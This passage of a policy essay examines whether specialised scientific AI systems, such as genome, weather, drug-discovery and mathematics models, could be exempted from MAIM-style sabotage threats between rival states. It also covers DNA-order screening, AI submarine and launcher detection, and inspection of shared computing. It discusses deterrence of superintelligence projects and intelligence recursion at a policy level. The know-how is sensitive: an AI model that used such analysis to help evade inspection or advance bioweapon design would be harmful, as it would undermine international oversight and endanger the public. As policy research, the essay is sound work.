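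Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model produced the design. On November 5, 2026, the White House announced a policy requiring recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI design tools.

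A company that receives no such funding could apparently still buy elsewhere. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening more broadly. Screening software will also need to improve, because current methods mostly look for similarity to known threats. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes predicting what a sequence would do, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case.

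Screening DNA orders could be a useful condition of an exemption, since a government can require it of every supplier in its territory. It would do little to stop a government's own weapons programme, which could make its own DNA, so a rival state would be relying on it to stop criminals and terrorists in the other country.

Pre-release assessment would examine a model before anyone outside the developer could use it. This best fits an exemption that depends on what a system can do, and the National Academies' if-then strategy offers a way to decide which models need assessment. However, Teran reports that several experts complain the field has produced many evaluations without first agreeing how much risk is acceptable. Until the field agrees on that, two governments could disagree about whether a model had passed.

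The United States does not yet require such an assessment for biological models in general. A July 2026 policy on high-risk research does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. Toby Webster of the nonprofit Sentinel Bio told Scientific American that the field is "running on a lot of goodwill". In China, an official five-tier classification puts AI for designing pathogens in the "major" or "especially major" risk tiers, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). Both governments recognise the hazard, so they might agree more easily on an exclusion for pathogen design than on a definition of "narrow".

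None of these measures is strong enough by itself. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reaches that conclusion about open models and DNA screening. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report from August 2026 listed nine strategies against AI-enabled biological weapons and called the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable.

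Several imperfect safeguards can stop far more attempts together than any one of them would alone, provided they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each stop 80% of attempts and work independently, fewer than 1% of attempts get past all three, but 20% do if all three fail against the same attempts. Data controls, managed access and DNA screening are reasonably different, but a well-equipped state could get around all three by using its own data, models and laboratories.

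### Weather and materials

Weather models need none of these conditions. They produce forecasts of the kind that national weather services already publish. An army might use a better forecast to plan an operation, but nobody can use one to make a pathogen.

Materials models are closer to biological ones because people can make the materials they propose. A new material might have military uses, for example in batteries or electronics. But a crystal does not copy itself or spread, so any harm would depend on how much a manufacturer could produce. The models' record of finding new materials is also weak, so there is little cause for alarm so far.

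Models that design drug-like molecules call for more caution than models that search for battery crystals, and the Congressional Research Service notes concerns about chemical as well as biological misuse. An exemption for "chemistry and materials" would put both kinds of model in the same class. It would be safer to list them separately and require an assessment only for models that design drug-like molecules.

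## Could a specialised system change the balance between states?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's paper proposing MAIM lists several possible AI "superweapons" that would each do only one job. This casts doubt on the assumption, made in the case for an exemption, that only general-purpose AI could threaten a rival state's survival.

The paper sorts these weapons by how much power they would give their owner. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. Examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy.

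The balance between states depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Three of the paper's examples would threaten it: sensing that reveals submarines, AI that pinpoints mobile missile launchers, and missile defence that stops the missiles launched in retaliation.

MAIM aims to prevent a strategic monopoly. Subnuclear weapons are a less likely target, since the paper that proposes MAIM also urges states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and make their own drones. But the paper also predicts that a state will lose its AI project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable. A government that feared a cyberattack on its whole power grid might act before it knew whether the system would give its rival a strategic monopoly or only a subnuclear weapon.

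### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines with sonar. This is getting harder because shipping is making the ocean noisier and engineers are making submarines quieter. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described how AI might help. Software could combine faint traces from thousands of sensors, including sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to steel hulls, and satellites used to look for wakes, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani both doubt that this would be enough.

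Most recent technical assessments agree. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that the only real improvement came from using AI to process signals from passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound. Sanchez considers this gain incremental and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

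Physics limits how much a better algorithm could help radar satellites find submarines. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) write in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves, so even a better algorithm could not find it this way.

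Countries can also protect their missile submarines with jamming and decoys. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that these will always limit what software can extract from noisy data, and expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. New sensors may even do more to protect missile submarines than to find them. China and Russia can install sensors near their own coasts to detect American submarines coming to hunt theirs, which is much easier than searching a distant ocean.

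Some engineers disagree. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, wrote in 2025 that AI is making the ocean transparent. A Chinese study reported by the South China Morning Post concluded that an AI system directing a submarine hunt could cut the submarine's chance of escape to 5%. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, replied that this would need many connected layers of sensors and probably a lot of data on each target's signature.

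Even the 5% figure would not make a first strike safe. If an attacker hunts ten submarines, and each has an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. To cut the risk to 1%, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of catching each submarine. If the escapes are linked because one flaw lets several submarines through, the overall risk is lower, but it cannot fall below 5%.

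China has more reason to worry than the United States, because its submarines are easier to hear. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China's current missile submarines as two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian ones. A modest improvement in sonar could therefore matter more to China. China evidently still thinks submarines are worth the money. Weitz of the Hudson Institute notes that in July 2026 a Chinese submarine test-fired a missile that flew more than 7,000 kilometres.

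### Finding launchers and stopping missiles

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. Governments parade them in public, so there are plenty of pictures to learn from, and satellites collect more images than analysts can examine. Optical satellites can see the ground only in daylight and when there is little cloud, which is about 30% of the time over land. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and have become much cheaper. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 military radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build. The Finnish company ICEYE now makes small ones for $5–10 million each. These cover far less ground, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

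Software would still have to distinguish launchers from other vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile whose mobile launcher looked like an ordinary lorry. Suppose 100 such launchers are on the roads among 200,000 lorries. A program that recognised 99% of the launchers and wrongly flagged 1% of the lorries would miss one launcher and flag about 2,100 vehicles, only 99 of them launchers.

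Recent wars provide mixed evidence. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers in 2025, a third of Iran's force, though CSIS also credits years of intelligence work and drones that Israel had smuggled into Iran. In 2026 the United States and Israel struck 13,000 targets in Iran within a month, with help from an AI-enabled targeting platform. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Iran was still hitting American forces in November. Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of more than 115 Iranian missile and drone strikes on 26 sites. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power could not safely leave even a small fraction of that capacity intact.

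CSIS is more pessimistic about the survival of China's launchers. In its model of an American nuclear strike in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads, even if China is on high alert. CSIS attributes these losses mainly to China's own choices about its forces, and still considers such an attack very difficult.

A missile defence would have to stop those last warheads. AI could help to distinguish them from decoys, but it would need training data that the other side has good reason to hide or falsify. Cost also favours the attacker. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender.

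Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI might do most of the engineering and administrative work in aerospace, making satellites, underwater drones and interceptors cheap enough for a disarming strike. This is the most worrying of the recent assessments, but the scenario depends on a broad lead in AI, and no single specialised tool would be enough. The danger would come mostly from general-purpose models, which an exemption for specialised systems would not protect.

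The more reassuring assessments also have a weakness, since they generally assume that the hunted side has time to adapt. Lalwani accepts that a very fast AI takeoff could change the calculation. That is another reason to worry more about general-purpose AI and recursion than about a sonar program.

The assumption behind the exemption is wrong in principle but probably close to right for now. An exemption should still exclude systems for tracking nuclear forces, even systems that work poorly, because a rival may believe they work well. Horowitz (2026) argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that nuclear states are more likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways when they have less confidence in their second strike.

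### Which civilian systems come close?

An ocean model that forecasts temperature and salinity well can help a navy estimate how far sonar will reach, because both affect how sound travels underwater. *Climate change and military power* (2024) found that climate change is shrinking the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied. But a submarine's captain could use the same forecast to choose where to hide, and the forecast doesn't include the location of any submarine.

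That information comes from sensors, which are harder to classify. Clark (2025) describes a Chinese network of seabed microphones, buoys and underwater vehicles that is used for ocean research and disaster monitoring as well as for hunting submarines. An exemption could cover a model that forecasts currents and temperatures but exclude the network and any software that picks out vessels from its recordings.

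Earth-observation models come closer to military use. A network that finds flooded fields in radar images could probably be retrained to find missile launchers, and the same satellites could supply images for both tasks. Fetter and Sankaran note that infrared sensors of the kind used to monitor forest fires and greenhouse gases can also detect rocket plumes.

Negotiators should therefore list weather forecasting separately from models that identify objects in images. They could also limit the resolution of the images, since pixels a kilometre across are fine enough to track a drought but too coarse to show a lorry.

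Materials discovery could improve weapons less directly. In field tests, the US Navy found that its SPY-6 radar, which uses the semiconductor gallium nitride, was 100 times more sensitive than the older radar. Winter-Levy suggests that AI might find materials for lighter, more agile interceptors. However, engineers would need years to turn a new material into a working defence, which would give a rival time to notice and respond. The rival would do better to negotiate limits on the radar or interceptor than to make threats over the search for materials. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar limits on missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

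### Deterrence and regulation as separate instruments

Protein and genome models have no obvious use in finding submarines or stopping missiles. Their main danger is biological, and Hendrycks and colleagues address bioterrorism through nonproliferation, a separate part of their strategy. They argue that threats of sabotage can restrain states' intentions, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments must limit terrorists' capabilities. The measures they propose include tracking AI chips, protecting model files from theft and building in safeguards against misuse.

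A biological model could therefore be safe from sabotage and still face much tighter controls than the reporting rules discussed earlier. For example, only vetted researchers might be allowed to use it.

Separating the two makes sense because a threat to somebody else's data centre will not deter a terrorist who has stolen a model. Rival governments also share an interest in keeping such models away from terrorists, so they have reason to cooperate even while they threaten each other over superintelligence.

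States have not always kept the methods separate, though. The MAIM paper's example of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme and was meant to prevent proliferation. Israel and the United States later attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from the air for much the same reason. A government that had given up sabotage only under MAIM could still attack a biology data centre and call it nonproliferation. The exemption would have to rule out sabotage on both grounds and specify what the other state may do instead.

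### A medical programme that makes weapons

A state could declare a vaccine programme and use its design model to develop a biological weapon, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons work behind a civilian front. Domestic controls would not stop this, because the government that issues the licences would itself be breaking the rules.

MAIM does not clearly apply either. The paper's list of superweapons includes no biological weapons, and a pathogen would not stop submarines already at sea from retaliating. The case belongs under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans such weapons however their makers design them, but it has no inspectorate.

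The argument for separation still holds, but the exemption has to be limited to civilian work, so a programme that makes weapons loses it. Even then, sabotaging an easily copied model would probably achieve little. The laboratories that produce the pathogen would be harder to replace.

Proving which kind of work a model is doing is a bigger problem, because its inputs may not reveal this. An exemption that a rival could cancel on suspicion alone would offer very little protection.

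### A state that will not secure its model

Suppose a state lets anyone download a model that could help design a pandemic virus. The state is not seeking dominance or making a weapon. It need not be a pariah, since even the United States has no general requirement to assess biological models before release.

This case weakens the argument more. Regulation works only if the responsible government is willing to regulate. If it isn't, other states can only persuade or pressure it. Hendrycks and colleagues include "small pariah states" among the rogue actors they would deny AI chips. Denying chips could work against a small country that has to import them, but it would work much less well against a great power with large stocks or its own factories. Biological models may not need many chips anyway.

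Sabotage might stop a model before its release but is useless once people have copied it. This adds to the danger, because it gives a frightened rival a reason to attack early, based on a guess about what the model will be able to do.

Negotiators could make good security a condition of the exemption. But a state that failed the condition would then face the threat of sabotage over biology, and the two instruments would no longer be separate. A different penalty would be better, such as losing access to foreign data or joint research, which the rival could restore once the state secured the model. This follows Pauly's advice to match each demand with its own punishment, and reserves the threat of sabotage for projects that seek dominance.

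Such penalties are slow and may fail. A government that believed a foreign model was about to make a pandemic much more likely probably would not feel bound by an exemption. Negotiators could therefore exclude models that design dangerous viruses from the exemption. The promise would then cover only biological models whose release would be much less alarming, so a rival would have less reason to break it.

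## How far do scientific systems depend on general-purpose models?

Even an exemption that excludes virus design and weapons would have to address the general-purpose models that scientific models are built on. Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) describe TxGemma, a drug-discovery model that Google made by further training Gemma 2, its general-purpose language model. A rival state's promise not to threaten TxGemma would not cover Gemma 2 or whatever Google trains next.

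One way to sort scientific systems is by how much of each would remain without general-purpose models. A weather model would work as before. TxGemma, which is built on a general-purpose model, could not exist. Some research systems would lose the part that plans the work but keep their specialised tools. In others, the general-purpose model does the science itself, so almost nothing would remain.

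### Models trained from scratch

Training for Evo 2 and GraphCast started from random parameters, so everything these models can do comes from DNA and weather records, respectively. Much of GraphCast's design is also specific to weather. The network first transfers the weather from a latitude–longitude grid to a coarser mesh of points around the globe. Connected points then exchange information 16 times, some of them over long distances, before the network converts the result back to the grid. GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, while the largest version of TxGemma has 27 billion.

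The engineers who build such models may well use a chatbot to write code. Losing the chatbot would delay the next version, but the current one would still work. An exemption for such a model can therefore cover the model and its training without mentioning general-purpose AI.

"Trained from scratch" needs a careful definition, though. A network can start from random parameters and still acquire a general-purpose model's abilities through distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Google trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models partly this way. Negotiators would have to restrict the training data as well as the starting point, for example by ruling out text or predictions produced by a general-purpose model. AlphaGenome 2 would meet this restriction, since it imitated earlier versions of itself that had learned only from biological data.

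### Language models tuned on scientific data

To make TxGemma, Google's researchers started with 66 public datasets on drugs and diseases. They turned each record into a written exercise with an instruction, a few sentences of background, a question and an answer. One question asks whether a molecule, written as a string of characters, can cross from the blood into the brain. The researchers then trained Gemma 2 on about seven million of these exercises, going through the set 12 times for a total of 67 billion tokens.

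The usual rule for training compute gives, for the largest version,

6 × (27 × 10^9) × (67 × 10^9) ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 operations.

Google had trained the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 13 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.1 × 10^24 operations. The scientific training added only about 0.5% to that total. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a laboratory could do this extra training and stay well below the cap, but training Gemma 2 from scratch would require an exception.

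Wang and colleagues found that extra training on drug exercises alone left the model with limited conversational ability. They also made a chat version, trained on a mixture of 30% drug exercises and 70% general ones, so that scientists could discuss predictions with it. A developer can evidently choose how much general ability to keep. Even if the loss of general ability were permanent, anyone could still download the original Gemma 2.

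Google and Yale University used the same approach for C2S-Scale, a model of individual cells that also has 27 billion parameters and is built on Gemma. Azizi and Perozzi (2025) announced it that October in *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*. The researchers represent a cell as a "sentence", a list of its genes' names with the most active first, so that a language model can read it. Google Research's *Teaching machines the language of biology* explains that the language model's underlying design is unchanged. An inspector who looked only at the network's structure would therefore see an ordinary language model.

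C2S-Scale, a tuned language model, has produced at least one finding that was confirmed in the laboratory. Researchers used it to look for drugs that would make cells display more of the molecular fragments by which the immune system recognises them, but only when a signalling protein called interferon was present. The model picked silmitasertib, an existing drug, and *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* reports that experiments confirmed the prediction in human cell models that were not in the training data. The finding is a long way from a treatment, but it is a scientific result, and a rule that protected only models trained from scratch would leave the model that produced it open to deterrent threats.

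Exempting a tuned model leaves open whether the general-purpose model it was built from is also exempt. This hardly matters for Gemma 2, because so many people have copies, but it matters a great deal for a model that nobody has trained yet. Suppose a company announces that its next general-purpose model, much stronger than any before, will be the basis for a cancer model. If the exemption also covered the general-purpose model, the company could protect 99.5% of its computing by promising to use the other 0.5% for the cancer model.

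The promise should therefore cover the extra training and the resulting model, and state that the base model is judged separately. The cancer researchers would then rely on a project that a rival might still sabotage, and some would find that unacceptable. Those who do could build on an older base model instead.

### General models that plan the work and call specialised tools

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes it as a set of agents built on Gemini, Google's leading family of general-purpose models. A scientist gives the system a research goal. One agent generates hypotheses, another criticises them and a third ranks them in a tournament, while a supervisor agent assigns the work. The system then refines the better hypotheses and repeats the process with them. In automated evaluations, the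 hypotheses kept improving as the system used more computing power.

In the best-known test, Co-Scientist suggested treating acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, with drugs developed for other purposes and with combinations of drugs. Laboratory tests on cells supported some of the suggestions. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that this evidence supports only the claim that the system generated candidates that then did well in laboratory tests under expert guidance. Experts still oversee such systems, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in scientific discovery.

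Agentic-Tx, which Google released alongside TxGemma, shows more clearly how a general model uses specialised ones. Gemini 2.5 runs it and can use 18 tools, including TxGemma, databases of genes and molecules, and web search. If a chemist asks how to make a drug more potent, Gemini has to search for possible changes to the molecule, use TxGemma to predict the effect of each, and choose each next step based on the results so far. On the chemistry and biology questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, Agentic-Tx scored 52% higher in relative terms than o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time.

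Other groups have built similar systems. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, has two agents that search the literature and one that analyses data. The Virtual Lab, another team of language-model agents, designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that worked in laboratory tests. Its agents used protein models of the kind an exemption would cover.

If the planner disappeared, the protein models and databases would still work, but a scientist would have to do the planning. Most of the research could continue, though more slowly, perhaps much more slowly. Replacing the planner with ordinary software would be harder. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) points out that in Co-Scientist and Robin a language model also judges which hypotheses are best, whereas a more formal system would calculate how strongly the data support each one.

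A rival has good reason not to exempt the planner. *Model Discovery Agent* also describes the AI Scientist, a 2024 system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that automates the whole cycle of machine-learning research. Language-model agents think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and draft a paper, and another language model reviews it. Co-Scientist uses much the same arrangement to study leukaemia. A better version of the AI Scientist, running on thousands of computers, would be close to what Hendrycks and Khoja mean by intelligence recursion.

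Negotiators could exempt the specialised tools and leave the planner's status unchanged. They might also try to restrict the planner to a fixed list of tools. A list like Agentic-Tx's would be easy to inspect, and it would stop the system from launching a training run by itself. But the planner could still write a training program as text, and somebody could run it elsewhere.

### General models that do the science themselves

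Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnoses patients in simulated cases by having a language model play several doctors who question the patient, order tests and argue about the diagnosis. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Generalist doctors working alone scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

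The study did not include specialists, who would usually handle the hardest cases, and a simulation cannot show whether patients would recover better. Microsoft is planning a hospital study in Boston to compare the system's assessments with those of doctors seeing the same patients.

MAI-DxO has no medical model of its own. Microsoft tried it with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). The table compares several language models on the difficult cases, with and without MAI-DxO. The o3 figures come from an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025).

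| Language model | Correct on its own | Correct with MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |
| o3 | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |

Microsoft's system helped every model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with the system still scored about ten points lower than GPT-5 without it. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the system. For strong models, much of the benefit was lower cost. In the earlier study, MAI-DxO could match o3's accuracy while cutting the estimated cost of tests and consultations from $7,850 to $2,397 per case.

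A general model can do well even without such a system. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. In the study, an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases, which it assessed at three points between the patient's arrival and admission.

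Mathematics has gone further in this direction. On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind released two number theory papers by Cogentic, a system of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work. The papers concern class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from the rule that every whole number splits into primes in only one way. A prediction from the 1980s covers the number systems made by adding the square root of a negative whole number. Under this prediction, their class groups contain, on average, exactly 2 elements for which combining five copies gives the group's identity element. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Google DeepMind announced that Cogentic had proved this case of the conjecture and that Lean, a program that checks proofs, had verified the main theorems.

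A week earlier, Google had released six papers, 274 pages in all, that Cogentic produced from the problem statements without any human mathematicians. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes two on factoring large whole numbers. One gives a method that improves the best guaranteed speed for the first time since 1992. The method has no practical use, because other methods whose speed nobody has fully proved are much faster on real computers. Another of the six improves the best guaranteed approximation to an equilibrium in two-player games, cutting the error from about 1/3 to 1/5.

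There is no scientific model to exempt in any of these cases. A rival that exempted MAI-DxO would protect some instructions and the software that passes messages between the agents, but not GPT-5.5, which supplies the medical ability. An exemption could only cover a use, such as a hospital's access to an existing model. That resembles the protection Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest for consumer services, and it would be reasonable to treat hospitals the same way.

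Cogentic is much less suitable for an exemption. The version of Gemini 4 used for the number theory is not public, so foreign experts cannot test it. Several of the November papers are also about algorithms, and a system that can find a better algorithm from a statement of the problem might also be used to find better ways to train neural networks. The systems now doing pure mathematics are among those a rival would most want to watch, even though the field sounds as harmless as weather forecasting.

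### Where specialised models still win

Excluding general-purpose models from the exemption could hold science back where they outperform specialised ones. In one of the broadest comparisons, by Wang and colleagues, TxGemma beat the best specialised model on 26 of 66 drug-development tasks, came close on 24 and did worse on 16. They took the specialised models' scores from public leaderboards and published papers, so the test conditions may not always have matched. Both kinds of model have improved since the comparison was published in April 2025.

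On these figures, a laboratory that had to go back to specialised models would lose accuracy on at most 26 tasks and do better on 16. It would also lose the convenience of using one model for everything. TxGemma needed less new data than the original Gemma 2 to learn to predict side effects in clinical trials, which is valuable because data in this field is expensive.

Specialised models remain well ahead in weather forecasting. A system like ECMWF's AIFS has to calculate detailed conditions for the whole atmosphere many times a day, and language models are poorly suited to this. They are probably also poorly suited to predicting the positions of a protein's atoms. Systems in which a general model directs the work, such as the Virtual Lab, still use specialised protein models to predict structures. In genetics, a more specialised model can do better even than another biological model, as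 AlphaMissense did against Evo 2 at judging protein mutations.

General models have caught up fastest where people already express problems and solutions in words or symbols. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal, but took up to three days on some problems. A year later, a version of the general-purpose Gemini scored 35 and earned a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the normal time limit. General models have also caught up quickly in medical diagnosis, because doctors have written down so much of their knowledge.

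An exemption limited to models trained from scratch would therefore protect most weather forecasting and much of the work on proteins and genomes, but only part of drug discovery and very little of the newest work in mathematics and diagnosis. It would probably cover a shrinking share of AI's contribution to science, though nobody seems to have measured that share. Developers still release specialised models, including AlphaGenome 2 and Biohub's protein models in 2026. But agents increasingly choose when to run such models and interpret the results, and an exemption for the specialised model alone would not protect that work.

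Medicine could also move partly back towards specialised models. Microsoft is working with the Mayo Clinic on a foundation model for healthcare, which it plans to release in 2027. If Microsoft builds it on an existing language model, as Google did with TxGemma, the base model will raise the same difficulty.

### When specialised work improves general AI

Specialised work can also speed up general-purpose AI, which affects how much of it a rival would be willing to exempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, from 2022, is close to the imaginary algorithm-discovery system considered earlier. Its developers trained it from scratch to play a game in which each winning sequence of moves is a correct way to multiply matrices. It found methods that multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual ones on particular chips. Such methods could make language models cheaper to train.

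AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on a wider range of problems. Gemini models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system builds on the best ones. It has improved results in pure mathematics. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average, and made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

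The 23% speed-up cut total training time by only 1% because the calculation was a small part of training. A calculation that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one had taken up about 5% of the total. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, as MIRI assumes, a 1% saving equals a little over three days of ordinary progress. One such improvement would not worry a rival much, but hundreds might, especially if AI found them without much human help.

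AlphaEvolve's evaluators, the programs that users must supply to score candidates, offer a practical way to separate its scientific uses from its industrial ones. Each evaluator shows what the system is looking for. One that measures how tightly shapes fit in a box is clearly different from one that times a calculation on an AI chip. Inspectors could ask to see every evaluator, although someone cheating might hide some. Even so, the model proposing the changes is Gemini, which is general-purpose, so an exemption could cover particular runs of AlphaEvolve but not the model.

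Specialised AI can also contribute to AI development through chip design. Google's AlphaChip is a specialised system that learned to arrange the components of a chip, and Google has used it to help design several generations of the chips on which it trains its AI. A group at the University of California, San Diego, found that older methods often did as well, but Google replied that the group had not given the system its usual pre-training. Even if AlphaChip is no better than older methods, a rival would have grounds to exclude it from an exemption because its purpose is to produce better AI chips.

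Genome models could contribute to language models in a less direct way, through network design. Most language models use attention, which compares each token with all the others and requires a lot of computation when the text is very long. DNA sequences are longer still, so Evo 2's developers combined attention with convolutions, which need less computation, in a design called StripedHyena 2. At 40 billion parameters, it trained 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as an efficient attention-based network. In 2025 the company Liquid AI, where some of the same researchers worked, used related convolutions in a small language model for phones.

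Hyena, the design from which StripedHyena 2 descends, was first tested on text in 2023 and only later applied to DNA, so the idea might have returned to language models without any help from biology. Sabotage would also be a poor way to stop such ideas from spreading, since developers publish them for anyone to use. The chance that work on genome models will improve language models therefore gives a rival little reason to refuse them an exemption. A rival would have more reason to worry about systems like AlphaTensor and AlphaChip, which are meant to produce better algorithms or chips.

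### Could science make do with existing general models?

One possible answer to this dependence is to freeze general-purpose AI at its current level. Scientists could keep using existing general models and tune them on new data, but nobody would train stronger ones. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach. MAIM would not require a freeze, but a rival could offer something similar by promising not to interfere with scientific work that relies on existing models, while still threatening projects that train new ones.

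A rival state would give up fairly little by leaving existing models alone, because the danger it fears most comes from the next model. Scientists could continue much of their current work. Google was still getting new results from the Gemma family in late 2025, and the extra training that produced TxGemma used only about a ninth of the compute that MIRI's cap allows.

A model whose parameters are frozen can also become more useful. MAI-DxO raised GPT-5.5's score on difficult cases from 72% to almost 87%, and Co-Scientist's hypotheses improved when it used more computing power. Specialised tools would also keep improving, and a frozen planner could use the new ones.

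But this would also make a freeze less reassuring. If better instructions and more computing can improve a frozen model's diagnoses, they can probably improve its AI research too. A state could use thousands of copies to look for better training methods and store the results. If the agreement later collapsed, the state could train a far stronger model than before, perhaps in a few weeks. Restrictions on research might prevent this, but MAIM doesn't include any.

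A freeze on general-purpose models would still set science back somewhat, and the loss would grow over time. If doctors had been limited to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Microsoft's system would have scored only 69%, while GPT-5 could reach 79% without that system. Mathematicians would have lost more, since Cogentic's results depend on a very recent model. The loss would be smallest in fields such as weather forecasting, where the best models do not depend on language models.

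The two sides would also have to agree on a date for the freeze, and each would prefer one just after it had finished training its own best model. Unreleased models make this harder, because a state could falsely claim that a model still in training at the freeze had existed before it. Negotiators could count only models that outsiders could already use, so that foreign experts could test them and record what they could do. But that would give companies a reason to release their strongest models shortly before the deadline, even if they had not finished safety checks.

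## What happens when exempt and threatened work share computers?

A weather or genome model developed without language models may still share a computer with one. Most large AI computers run many projects at once, so a rival state that had promised to spare exempt science could find some of it running on the machine it wanted to disable.

### Why the same chips do both kinds of work

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, whether the numbers represent words, amino acids or air pressure. Google trained the language model PaLM on 6,144 chips of the same type it used for the weather model GraphCast. In GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission spurs new government industry partnership model*, NVIDIA's Ian Buck describes supplying Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory near Chicago, with the same hardware and software that all the major AI labs use.

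Even ordinary scientific software can run on these chips. Physics simulations usually calculate with 64-bit numbers, while developers can train language models with much less precise 8-bit numbers. *Isambard-AI* (2024) reports that the British supercomputer it describes can perform over 21 × 10^18 operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 0.25 × 10^18 with 64-bit numbers. Someone walking around the machine could not tell which kind of work it was doing.

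A machine like this consists of hundreds or thousands of nodes, each a computer with a few AI chips. A user asks for a number of nodes for a number of hours, and a program called a scheduler puts the job in a queue and starts it when enough nodes are free. When the job ends, the scheduler gives the nodes to somebody else. A node might work on a protein model on Monday and a language model on Tuesday. Jobs running at the same time share the same network, storage, cooling and power.

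### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science, in November 2025. The executive order, which supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood quotes, combines the Department of Energy's supercomputers with secure cloud services. Researchers are to use them to train scientific foundation models and build agents that automate research.

The Genesis Mission would be hard to exempt as a whole. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. The newest include work on enzyme design, RNA structures and fusion, but also on faster design of microchips for extreme environments. The department now calls this work "Super Intelligence" for science, which is an unfortunate name if rivals are threatening to sabotage superintelligence projects.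 Lockwood argues that much of the early funding was existing research money under a new label, so a rival that chose targets by that label would be threatening work that predates the programme.

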